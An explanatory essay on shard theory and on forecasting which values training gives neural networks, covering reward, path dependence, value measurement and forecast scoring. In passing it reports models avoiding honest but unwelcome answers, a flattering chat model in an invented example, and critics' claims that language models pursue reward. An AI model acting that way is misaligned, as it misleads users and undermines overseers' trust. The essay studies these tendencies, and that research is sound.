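# Can we predict which values a neural network will acquire from its training?

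## What shard theory says about how trained systems get their values

Engineers build a modern AI system by exposing a neural network to data and feedback and adjusting it until it does its tasks well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Any values the system has come from this process. A value here is a lasting tendency to favour some kinds of outcome or conduct over others. Researchers measure values by what the system chooses when the options conflict, such as whether a language model gives a user the true answer or the flattering one. No established theory lets engineers predict before training which values a given training process will produce.

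Shard theory is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. It attempts to explain how training gives a system its values. Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, began it in 2022. In their account, a trained system's values consist of many separate influences on its decisions. Each is active only in some contexts and exists because training strengthened it in similar contexts before. Their main example is the human brain, which they take to learn in much the same way as an artificial network.

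### How training changes a network

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Text or images go in as numbers, the network combines them with its weights layer by layer, and an output emerges at the end. The architecture is the fixed plan of the calculation: how many layers there are, of what kind, and how they connect. Training leaves the plan alone and changes the weights. For this, engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output falls short of the output they want. An algorithm then works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves all the weights a short step in the direction that lowers it:

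θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η for the step size. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times, each time making a small adjustment computed from a handful of examples. The formula has no term for values, which are a by-product of these adjustments.

Language models go through several kinds of training in sequence. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, each later stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced. Pretraining comes first and supplies most of a model's knowledge. The network learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Some of the K2-Horizon models trained on about 22 trillion tokens.

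Developers then refine the pretrained model's behaviour, typically with three methods that *WildTrace* (2026) describes. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate well-crafted answers to prompts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) usually follows. It trains on triplets of a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse. The model does not generate new answers during this stage, as *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates answers and receives scores for them, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. GRPO, a common form of RL for language models, compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt. Developers increasingly publish checkpoints from the whole sequence. *Instella-MoE Technical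 Report* (2026) describes the release of checkpoints from pretraining, SFT, DPO, RL and the stages between, which let outsiders examine the same model before and after each stage.

Developers often discover unwanted tendencies after training has produced them. The K2-Horizon team reports that extensive training on long tasks made its small models prone to repetitive loops. The team responded with a brief extra stage of preference training on pairs mined from the models' own looping outputs. Pope and Turner want a theory that would let developers predict such faults instead of relying on someone to notice them.

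### Reward is a signal that changes weights

It is natural to suppose that a system trained on reward will come to want reward. Turner disputed this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay that supplied much of shard theory's starting point. The simplest RL algorithm shows what he had in mind. After the system takes action a in situation s and receives reward R, the algorithm changes the weights as follows:

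θ_new = θ_old + η R ∇ log π(a | s)

The term π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in situation s. The reward R is a multiplier, so a large positive R produces a large step that makes the action more likely, and a negative R makes it less likely. The network need not receive R as an input. In this equation, reward only determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces what the network has just done.

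Turner gives the example of a person who trains an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. When the person presses the button, the agent's active computations are those for recognising trash, grasping it and moving it to the can, so the update strengthens them. Suppose the agent later learns that the button causes the updates. Turner argues that this knowledge gives it no reason to seize the button, because its training has strengthened trash-handling and never button-pressing. He concludes that reward is not the target, meaning both that trained agents will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake, and that a reward function does not express how good outcomes are.

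Only the first conclusion is a forecast, and Turner has qualified it. He limited the argument mainly to a family of algorithms that adjust the policy directly, and he allowed that agents probably acquire some weaker desire for reward. In 2025 he made the larger concession that a network pretrained on human text may contain thoughts about reward before any RL begins, and that RL could then strengthen those thoughts along with the rest. Critics hold that current language models do pursue reward. A theory of learned values therefore has to use the details of training to predict whether a network will seek reward, because the word "reward" doesn't settle the question.

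Pope applies the same reasoning to pretraining. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that OpenAI's GPT-4 was trained by minimising predictive loss, but that this is not its goal unless someone prompts it in a very odd way.

### Shards

If reward strengthens computations, it is natural to study the computations it strengthens. A shard is a computation inside an agent that is active in certain contexts, influences the agent's decisions and exists because of past reinforcement. In a short community definition, Udell and Noosphere89 apply the term to both biological and artificial networks.

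Pope and Turner's standard example is a baby and a pouch of juice. The baby's brain starts with a few simple built-in reward circuits, one of which responds to sugar. When the baby happens to get some juice into its mouth, that circuit fires. A process they call credit assignment then strengthens the computations that led to the taste, such as the one that moved a hand towards the pouch. Those computations activate more readily the next time the baby sees a pouch, and they grow stronger if they lead to juice again. In time the baby has a juice-shard, which favours plans that have led to juice in the past. The shard concerns juice as an object in the baby's picture of the world, more than the taste or the reward. The baby also has other shards, such as ones for playing with toys or for the company of adults. Several shards that activate and deactivate with the surroundings would explain why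 a child turns from an interesting adult to the bottle and back again, which looks inconsistent if one assumes a single goal.

According to shard theory, adult values form in the same way. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice of Pope and Turner's main post, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. Seeing the smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before the reward, such as the decision to meet up or to tell a joke. This creates an influence towards friendship that is active in social settings.

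In *Shard Theory* (2022), David Udell, who worked with Turner's group, argued that credit assignment crudely strengthens everything that was active shortly before the reward, including useless twitches, and that only repetition separates the computations that reliably lead to reward from those that happened to be running. An agent should therefore end up with many values, each attached to something that went along with reward during training. Udell also treats supervised learning as the special case of RL in which a model's outputs do not affect what it sees next. If he is right, ordinary fine-tuning experiments, which are much easier to run than RL experiments, can also test the theory.

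### Two claims that need a predictive theory

In December 2022 Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher outside the shard theory team, summarized the programme in nine theses, two of which directly concern prediction.

Thesis 6 is that value formation depends heavily on the path of training and relatively little on architecture. For example, suppose a simple learning agent begins with a low estimate of every action's worth and always picks the action with the highest estimate. The first route that earns it anything now looks better than all the untried ones, so it repeats that route forever, however good the alternatives are. A different first step could have led it to settle on a different route. Shard theorists expect almost all current RL methods to be highly path dependent, partly because an agent's early values influence its later training. Udell gives the example of heroin, which activates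 the brain's reward circuits very strongly. Most people avoid it because they foresee what it would do to everything else they care about, so the reinforcement never happens.

The claim about architecture is that two different kinds of large network, trained on the same data in the same order, would arrive at broadly similar values. Chan called this very controversial, and even Pope, a founder of shard theory, does not think the history of reward fully determines values. On AXRP he said that the layout of the brain and the amount of noise in its neurons probably influence values as well, and that the noise in a network's training algorithm affects how it generalises. He also described an experiment with rats that had known a salt-water sprayer only as something unpleasant. After an injection that imitated severe salt deprivation, they went straight to the sprayer, though no reward had ever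 taught them to do so. Pope's explanation is that the genome supplies a small built-in rule that links a bodily need to what the animal has learned about its surroundings.

According to thesis 7, designers can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing the reward schedule, which is their plan for what situations the agent meets and when it receives reward. Turner sketched a schedule for training an AI to care about diamonds. Most other approaches to alignment assume that nobody could write a reliable schedule without a further breakthrough, such as the ability to read a network's goals from its weights. Chan accepted that a suitable schedule exists in principle but doubted that it would be easy to find.

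The programme's practical aims depend on this thesis. Udell's *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme* (2022) proposes first to "master the theory of value formation in trained intelligences", and then to use that theory, together with tools for inspecting a model's reasoning, to instil a chosen value in a powerful language model. Udell conceded that these preparations contain almost all of the original alignment problem. At the time, his group was trying to get a language model to play text adventures well enough for RL to work at all.

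### Forward prediction and inverse design

Thesis 7 contains two demands, which Thomas Kwa separated in *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* (2022). Researchers must find the map from reward schedules to behaviour, and they must then invert it. The map can be written as a conditional probability:

P(V | A, θ₀, D, H)

This is the probability that training ends in values V, given the architecture A, the starting weights θ₀, the data D and the reinforcement history H, the ordered record of situations, actions and rewards on which the system trained. The output is a distribution because some chance remains, for instance in the order of the examples in D. According to Thesis 6, changing A should alter this distribution little, while changing the order of events in H may alter it a great deal. Udell's group also conjectured that shards form only around concepts that the network already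 represents when reinforcement arrives. Pretraining on D would then determine which values are possible, and the reinforcement in H would select among them.

Forward prediction means saying, before training, which values a given process will produce. A difficulty appears at once, because nobody has H before training. The system's own actions help to determine which situations it meets and which rewards it gets. What designers do have is the reward schedule S, so a forecast has to average over the histories that S might lead to:

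P(V | A, θ₀, D, S) = Σ_H P(V | A, θ₀, D, H) × P(H | A, θ₀, D, S)

The forecast is precise if most of the likely training histories lead to similar values. If small early differences lead to different values, the forecast is uncertain even for someone who knows the first factor perfectly.

Inverse design starts from a target V* and looks for data and a schedule that make P(V* | A, θ₀, D, S) close to one. This is harder than predicting values from training, partly because every training process produces some values, but there may be no available process that leads to V*. Kwa and Udell wrote that, for the plan to work, powerful systems must have no strong built-in bias against the desired property, and the variables designers control must be sufficient to specify it. Prediction errors also matter more in a search than in a single forecast, because the schedule with the best predicted result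 among thousands of candidates is quite likely to be one whose prediction is too optimistic.

Someone also has to describe the target values. Pope doubts that people can fully describe human values, and compares the problem to copying a painting. A camera captures what its maker thought to record, but a painter who repeats the original process may also reproduce details nobody listed, such as the texture of the brushwork. He therefore prefers to recreate the process that gives humans their values, and he is sceptical that any method exists for aligning a system to an arbitrary goal. This makes Thesis 7 most plausible as a claim about some range of reachable values.

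When a system is cheap and its faults are visible, designers can skip the theory and work by trial and error, training the system, testing it and adjusting the schedule, as the K2-Horizon team did with its loops. But two systems may behave identically throughout training and differently in situations that training never contained. Kwa therefore argued that selecting on behaviour alone cannot guarantee the intended result, and that designers would also need tools for seeing inside the network, or feedback on how it reaches its answers.

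Path dependence, where the order of training affects the result, makes forecasting harder but gives designers another means of control. Kwa made the related point that every way in which real training departs from an idealised, order-free learner implies, in theory, some way to shape behaviour better than by rewarding performance on the objective alone. Thesis 7 requires training to be sensitive to designers' choices and fairly insensitive to other factors.

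The shard theory programme could fail because the theory is too vague to yield definite forecasts, a criticism made early on. Udell himself wrote in 2022 that "all that shard science is yet to be done", and that the attempt would probably not succeed. The programme could also fail because training is too erratic for any theory to forecast well. Chan raised the possibility that final values depend chaotically on the path training takes, or on the random starting weights.

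Even a map that works on today's models might fail for stronger ones. Kwa and Udell's list of requirements includes that the measured relations hold beyond weak systems and that the description in terms of shards still works as systems grow more capable. Kwa gave examples of how it might stop working. A shard for helping people could depend on cues that were present in training but are missing from the situations a much more powerful system meets. Training could also hold that shard at a limited level of intelligence while other shards kept improving, until it had little influence on the system's behavior.

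## What would be predicted, and how to score a prediction

To check a prediction of the values a network will acquire, we need a way to measure them in the trained network. Researchers disagree about how to do this, and some doubt that language models have values stable enough to measure.

### Two senses of "value"

Shard theorists use the word "value" broadly enough to cover any shard. A language model that tends to start its feedback on poems with a compliment has a value in this sense, even if the tendency disappears when the same user submits code.

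Measurement usually relies on a narrower sense of "value". In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) take their definition from the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who described values as standards that guide action and become most apparent under challenge. In their test, an agent must choose between two actions, each recommended by a different value. For example, a user might ask for an opinion on a weak poem, where candour calls for one reply and kindness for another. A language model then scores how well the chosen action fits a given value. The average of these scores over all the situations that involve the value is a number between 0 and 1.

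That average can hide differences between contexts, which are central to shard theory. A model that is always candid about code and always flattering about poems could score 0.5 for candour, and so could a model that picks at random each time. Shard theorists would want to predict which of these two models a training process produces, so a fair test of their theory needs a separate score for each context. In the wide sense, almost any regularity counts as a value, so a forecaster who looks hard enough will find one that fits the forecast. A checkable forecast therefore has to be about choices between conflicting values, in contexts named beforehand.

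### One model, three answers

The values a researcher measures in a model can depend on the test. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chat model puts honesty above pleasing its users (the model and numbers here are invented). On a questionnaire, the model rates honesty 6 and pleasing people 2 on a six-point scale. When given 200 short situations, each with a candid reply and a flattering one, it picks the candid reply in 55% of them. The developer then simulates 200 conversations in which users describe a business plan with a serious flaw and ask for help with the next step. The model mentions the flaw in 25% of them.

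The model strongly favours honesty on the questionnaire, barely favours it in the forced choices, and mostly pleases the user in conversation. All three measurements may be accurate. A model can answer a questionnaire by describing a good assistant, which it can learn to do from ordinary text. A forced choice includes the candid reply, so the model only has to recognise it. In conversation, the model has to raise an unwelcome subject unprompted.

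Real models show similar gaps. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models with 47 people and found, in both groups, only limited agreement between the values they endorsed on a questionnaire and those they expressed in concrete decisions. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that models' consistency across related questionnaire items, which researchers often read as a sign of a stable disposition, did not appear in the probabilities of what the models would generate.

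In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let 20 models choose which of two questions to answer, then required them to answer it. All 20 tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. A test that gives the model no choice of question would miss this tendency.

### Are the preferences steady enough to predict?

The best-known evidence that they are comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They showed 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and required a bare "A" or "B" in reply. After asking repeatedly and in both orders, they fitted a statistical model in which each outcome x has a utility that varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

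P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the standardised gap into a probability. The formula fits well only if the choices follow one underlying ranking, apart from noise. The fit improved as models grew. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest models. Asked open questions, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny such preferences when someone asks outright.

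In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) doubted that results like these describe the model. They put opinion-survey questions to five leading models of the time and changed only the format, for instance by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of the option's text. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). They also repeated the comparison of lives with GPT-4o, which favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

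The neutral answers may mean that GPT-4o has no ranking of nationalities, and that the one seen in the forced choices came from incidental details of wording. Or GPT-4o may have learned to reply "no preference" to such questions, while a ranking still affects its choices when that reply isn't available. Khan and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, but they accept that preferences may be stable in particular circumstances.

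*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes coherence about the content of a choice from invariance to irrelevant features of the question. A model could rank outcomes consistently within each wording of a question but differently across wordings. Mazeika and colleagues mainly tested coherence, and Khan and colleagues mainly tested invariance.

The 2026 work on coherence partly supports Mazeika and colleagues. Wang and colleagues, whose models had to carry out the tasks they chose, also found fewer cycles and stronger preferences in more capable models. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from the 2025 study and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. Models then chose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should choose a more attractive version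 at least as often as a less attractive one. On average, this held for only 59.5% of the curves plotting choice frequency against attractiveness, although the models nearly always ordered the versions correctly when comparing them directly.

Ajayi and colleagues found that the pass rate did not rise steadily with model size. With reasoning switched off, the small, middle and large versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed on 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3% of curves. Reasoning raised all three figures but lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5. The test is strict, because one dip among seven steps fails the whole curve, and the result is compatible with the finding that larger models produce fewer outright cycles. The choices were still quite predictable. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple regression that predicted choices from an outcome's place on its ladder and the alternative it faced. Given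 one held-out choice that the outcome won and one that it lost, the regression gave the win the higher probability 91.8% of the time, against 66.4% when they shuffled the places on the ladder.

One ranking plus noise may also be the wrong description. It implies that if a model chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time, it chooses x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that seven open-weight models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even with wording and order held fixed. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, one model picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single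 ranking did.

This resembles shard theory's picture of many influences on one system. But Chawla and colleagues make no claims about mechanism. In their mixture, a ranking applies with a fixed probability, whereas shards respond to context. The models also broke the rule on questions with correct answers, such as which of two cities has more people, so the violations need not reflect competing values.

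Tests of invariance have given worse results, at least for particular questions. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options. Several model families often changed their answer when the order of the options was swapped, mainly for horizons of one to five years. At the extreme horizons, most models kept their answer when the labels changed. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) revisited a finding, from a single prompt, that GPT-4o seldom gave the utilitarian answer to a trolley problem, in which one death would prevent several. After a rewording that removed flaws in the prompt, GPT-4o gave that answer 99–100% of the time. A forecast of GPT-4o's "utilitarianism" would therefore have been scored right or wrong depending on the prompt used.

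The answers a model is allowed to give matter as much as the wording of the questions. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the ranking implied by their choices in dilemmas, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. When models could answer neutrally only on the abstract questions, the correlation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, because its weak preferences dropped out. When models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, many declined to choose so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

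Preferences that predict a model's choices may not predict its other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings to the forced choices of seven models, and these rankings predicted held-out choices 94.4% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund some outcome if the work won a competition. Work done for a highly ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one in 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The same judges preferred the work 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged the model to try hard, so the test could detect differences in quality. The rankings therefore did not predict the quality of the work, though models may have strong preferences without working harder for them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large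 Language Models* (2026) likewise found that, in economic games, the outcomes of models' choices differed from those implied by their separately elicited preferences, most consistently in the model's own payoff.

These results make it reasonable to forecast a model's choices in a stated format, averaged over several wordings and both orders of the options. They give little reason to expect one ranking to hold everywhere. Researchers who care about a model's conduct in open conversation will have to measure it there.

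### Four grades of prediction

The simplest forecast gives only the direction of a change, for example that the chat model will pick the candid reply more often after fine-tuning on a certain dataset. Some change is almost certain, so the forecast needs a threshold, such as a rise larger than the drift that harmless training causes in the same model. The direction is usually obvious for the value being trained, since training on candid replies should raise candour. Forecasts about other values are more informative. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Tendencies that nobody thought to test for are even harder to predict. Wang and colleagues found that models disliked real-estate tasks, a preference with no obvious source in training.

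A forecast of size is more useful, because a developer may accept a slight loss of candour and refuse a large one. Raw differences can mislead when the starting points differ, so Liu and colleagues measure the change as a share of the room available. If a is the score before training and a′ the score after it,

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a

G = (a′ − a) / a if a′ < a

If candour rises from 0.55 to 0.73, it has gained 0.18 of a possible 0.45, so G is 0.4. If it falls to 0.33, it has lost 0.22 of a possible 0.55, so G is −0.4. A forecast of the size of the change should come closer to the result than both a forecast of no change and the average change in earlier runs.

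A developer also needs to know how much results vary between runs, because repeating the same training with a new seed, the number that fixes its random choices, can produce a different model. Suppose five runs end with candour scores of 0.73, 0.70, 0.75, 0.71 and 0.41. The average is 0.66, but someone who trains once will probably get a model near 0.72 and has perhaps one chance in five of getting a much worse one. Testing a forecast of this variation takes many runs, and repeated measurements of each finished model to separate differences between models from noise in the test. If a forecaster gives ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, about 80 results in 100 should fall inside them. Among forecasters who manage this, the one with the narrowest ranges is best.

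The most ambitious forecast is inverse design, in which the designer chooses a value and specifies a training recipe that will produce it. A designer might predict that a recipe will yield a candour score of at least 0.9 with no loss of kindness, then train several new models with it. Reaching the target would not by itself show that the designer has a theory, since engineers also reach targets by trial and error. The recipe counts as a prediction only if the designer fixed it before training any model with it, and it should do better than the recipe competent engineers would have tried first. A designer could succeed without knowing how every kind of training affects values, provided they can reliably predict the effects of some range of training and the target falls within that range.

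### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a forecaster estimates, for each of 100 planned training runs, the probability that the model will become more flattering, and 22 of the models later do. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has a similar proportion in its benchmark for forecasting faults before fine-tuning. Someone who always answers "no" would be right 78 times, but would have learned nothing about any particular run and would never warn a developer about a bad one.

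The Brier score, the usual measure for probabilities, is the average squared distance between forecast and result:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. "Always no" scores 0.22, and giving every case 50% scores 0.25. Giving every case 22% scores

(22 × 0.78² + 78 × 0.22²) / 100 = 0.172

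No other constant forecast scores better. The 22% is the base rate, the frequency of the event among cases of this kind, so someone who knows only the base rate can score 0.172.

A forecaster with some insight might give a 50% chance to 30 of the runs and 10% to the other 70. If 15 of the 30 and seven of the 70 become more flattering, the Brier score is 0.138, clearly better than 0.172. But if forecasts of 50% or more count as "yes", this forecaster is right 78 times, the same as the person who always says "no".

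AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the probability that the forecaster gave a higher number to a randomly chosen run that became more flattering than to a randomly chosen run that did not, with ties counting half. Ajayi and colleagues' 91.8% is an AUROC. A constant forecast gets 0.5, a perfect ranking gets 1, and the forecaster with some insight gets 0.74. AUROC does not measure whether the probabilities are realistic, so a forecaster who gave 90% and 60% to the same two groups would also get 0.74.

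| Forecast for the 100 runs | Accuracy | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for every run ("always no") | 78% | 0.220 | 0.50 |
| 22% for every run | 78% | 0.172 | 0.50 |
| 50% for 30 runs, 10% for 70 | 78% | 0.138 | 0.74 |
| 90% for the same 30 runs, 60% for 70 | 22% | 0.361 | 0.74 |

For example, one language model that Chen and colleagues tested as a forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.785, but its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than the score from always forecasting 22%. Its forecasts could help a developer decide which datasets to inspect first, but they would be a poor guide to whether a given dataset is safe enough to use.

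Beating the overall base rate is a minimum. Some faults may appear after fine-tuning far more often than others, and a forecaster who knows only this will beat 0.172 without understanding any dataset. A fairer comparison uses the base rate for each fault, estimated from earlier runs because nobody knows the final 22% in advance. The number of cases can also make a forecaster's success look more reliable than it is. If the 100 runs use only five datasets, the results will tend to move together, and a good guess about one dataset may account for most of the success.

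Finally, the forecast must come before the result. The imaginary chat model gives three different answers about honesty, so someone who expected training to make it honest and someone who expected the opposite could each find a measurement that supports their forecast. If researchers have twelve ways of measuring a value, and each is equally likely to go up or down independently of the rest, the chance that at least one matches a forecast of direction is 4,095 in 4,096. Real measurements of one model are not independent, so the true chance is lower, but a match is still easy to find if researchers can choose the measurement afterwards. For this reason, Khan and colleagues recommend pre-registration, a practice from the social sciences in which researchers write down their method and expectations before running a study. Language models used as forecasters need an extra precaution, because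 their training text may already contain the published result.

A forecast in this form might give a 70% probability that the chat model will choose the candid reply in at least 65% of the 200 situations after fine-tuning on a named dataset with three new seeds. The rate would be averaged over both orders of the replies.

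## Whether shard theory makes claims that could prove false

Some early readers of shard theory complained that it rules out no result of training, because an observer can attribute whatever a trained system does to its shards. If they are right, the theory cannot supply the forecasts its founders hoped for, because it gives no reason to expect one result more than another.

### The charge

This complaint applies a standard from the philosopher Karl Popper, who called a theory falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of the psychologist Alfred Adler, who traced much of human conduct to feelings of inferiority, could say that the murderer needed to prove to himself that he dared to commit a crime,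 and that the rescuer needed to prove to himself that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper argued that nothing either man did could have counted against Adler's theory. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that the sun bends starlight by a definite amount, and astronomers might have measured a different amount at the eclipse of 1919.

The argument against shard theory is that a scientific theory must rule out some observations, and shard theory doesn't rule out anything a trained system might do. It has no exact definition of a shard, no procedure for finding the shards in a given network, and no rule for how several shards combine to produce one decision. So when a trained system does something unexpected, a shard theorist can always name a shard that would have caused it.

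Chan pointed out all three gaps in his December 2022 summary, but he did not draw that conclusion. He thought experiments on small networks could test many of the theory's claims, and urged the team to find a working definition of a shard. A harsher critic wrote that shard theory is "not a theory, or even a hypothesis", and only restates a common assumption among machine-learning researchers that networks are sets of rules of thumb. Turner answered that people who make this assumption usually picture many shallow statistical rules side by side, whereas shard theory is about how such rules interlock and gradually build up intelligence.

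One of Turner's examples shows why critics worry. On his website, he says shard theory predicts that people care more about those they can see. A person's concern for a friend called Bill formed mostly in Bill's presence, so it is most active when Bill is in view. But everyone already knew that people care more about those they can see, so this does not test the theory. A test the theory could fail would compare Bill with a friend the person has known only through years of letters. If reinforcement history matters as shard theorists say, a letter should prompt more concern for the pen friend than for Bill. If people instead have a built-in tendency to sympathize more with those they can see, the history of the friendship should matter much less.

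Turner has also joked about how easy it is to name shards. In one post, he had GPT-4 list a model's shards, and the list included a "Procrastination Shard" that kept suggesting one more forum post to read.

### What counts as a shard

Read literally, the definition of a shard covers nearly everything in a trained network. Most networks contain units that respond to some inputs and hardly at all to others. Nearly all these units have some effect on the output, and training has shaped their weights. On this reading, saying that a network consists of shards adds nothing to saying that it was trained.

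A commenter on Pope and Turner's main post made a similar objection by comparing their account to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Such a system has one part that represents the board internally, one that proposes moves, and a value network that estimates how good a position is. The commenter argued that shard theory just replaces the value network with a collection of shards, and that this leads to no new prediction because a value network already learns to respond differently to different positions. The commenter also asked whether shards are a way of describing any network in terms people understand, or a claim about which kind of network training produces.

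If "shard" is only a descriptive term, shard theory makes no claim that could prove false. But Pope and Turner clearly mean to make a claim about the kind of network that training produces, and that claim could be false. Suppose an agent worked out its distance to the exit in every maze it met and always took the step that shortened it. Its movements would vary from maze to maze, but a single goal would explain them all. If training generally produced agents like this one, shard theory would be false. However, there are many intermediate cases between an agent with a single goal and one with dozens of separate influences, and Pope and Turner have not said which of them would count against the theory.

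Another commenter listed questions that a precise theory should answer. How many neurons make up a shard? Does that number change over time? Do neurons move between shards during training? Do shards ever steer an agent away from situations that would activate opposing shards? Chan knew of no way to find the shards in a network, so nobody could answer these questions by inspecting one.

A theory can be testable without such a procedure. When Gregor Mendel crossed peas, he did not know what his hereditary factors were made of or where in the plant to look for them. He could still predict that about three-quarters of the second generation would show the dominant trait, because he had a rule for how factors combine: each plant has two, passes on one at random, and shows the dominant trait if it has at least one dominant factor. Shard theory has no comparable rule for how shards combine, and this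 is the most serious of the three gaps.

### How shards combine

Pope and Turner describe shards as making bids to a planner, the part of the agent that settles on a course of action. According to Chan, they make no specific claims about what form the bids take, how the planner works or how much weight each shard has. In a footnote he sketched a toy rule. Each shard i has a score sᵢ(c) in context c, and the agent follows one shard's advice, chosen with a probability that grows with its score. If the shard recommends each plan a with probability qᵢ(a), then

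pᵢ(c) = exp(sᵢ(c)) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ(c))

π(a | c) = Σᵢ pᵢ(c) qᵢ(a)

Here pᵢ(c) is the chance that the agent follows shard i, and π(a | c) is the chance that it adopts plan a. If the number of shards is unlimited, this rule can fit any behaviour. A theorist can assign one shard to each context, give it an overwhelming score there and have it recommend whatever the agent did. The formula then matches the agent's past behaviour but doesn't predict what the agent will do in a new context.

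A limit on the number of shards changes this. Suppose that a baby has only a juice-shard and an adult-shard, with these invented figures for what each recommends:

| Plan | Juice-shard | Adult-shard |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the juice | 90% | 10% |
| Go to the adult | 5% | 80% |
| Go to the toys | 5% | 10% |

Under the two-shard account, the baby must go to the toys between 5% and 10% of the time in any context, so a baby that went to them 60% of the time would refute it. Measuring how often the baby goes to one of the three options also determines how often it goes to the other two. If it goes to the juice half the time in some room, it must go to the adult 42.5% of the time and to the toys 7.5% of the time.

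A shard theorist could save the account by adding a toy-shard. But shards must come from past reinforcement, so the theorist would then have to claim that playing with toys brought the baby reward in similar surroundings. Although nobody keeps a full record of a baby's rewards, engineers can keep one for a neural network, so others can check this kind of claim about networks. The reinforcement requirement also makes shard theory narrower than some rival models. Chan gave the example that if the baby's brain has never tried thinking of a juice pouch as a way of getting juice, nobody should expect the juice-shard to produce that thought more than any other random action.

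The word "similar" leaves another loophole. According to the forum wiki's entry *Shard Theory*, reinforcement makes a shard more likely to trigger again on similar inputs. A theorist who decides whether a blue bottle is similar to a red pouch only after seeing whether the baby reached for the bottle has not made a prediction. Fixing a measure of similarity beforehand, perhaps the distance between the network's internal representations of the two objects, would close the loophole.

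### A language for stating theories

Jacy Reese Anthis, a social scientist, suggested in 2022 that people were expecting the wrong thing from shard theory. By "theory" he meant a generalisation of data that could prove false. Pope and Turner seemed to him to be developing a language in which someone might later state such a theory. He compared their work to two methods for reasoning about cause and effect, Donald Rubin's potential outcomes and Judea Pearl's causal diagrams. With potential outcomes, for example, a researcher defines a drug's effect on a patient as the difference between how the patient would fare with it and without it. This definition is compatible with any drug working or failing, but it lets a researcher say exactly what "the drug works" means and then test whether it does.

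Anthis divided the work into a hunch about the brain, a question, a theory of human values that was starting to answer the question, and insights for aligning AI systems. The question was how the brain ensures alignment with its own values and how to use that knowledge for AI. He also thought the word "shard" was less central than it looked, and suggested that the main post on human values would lose very little if "value" replaced it.

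On this view, shard theory is a language, and calling it unfalsifiable is like calling algebra unfalsifiable. But the programme also has practical aims, and designers cannot choose a reward schedule using a language alone. They would need falsifiable claims in that language, such as claims about which schedules produce which shards.

### Going right and going to red

Turner conceded to Anthis that the name "shard theory" may have been a mistake and that the programme was not yet ready to make precise predictions, but maintained that it already made informal ones. In his example, engineers train an agent by RL on mazes in which it starts on the left and the exit, a red square, is somewhere in the right half. Turner expected the agent to learn one tendency to go right and another to go to red things. In a new maze, it might go to a red square if it saw one and go right otherwise, and it would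 do either competently.

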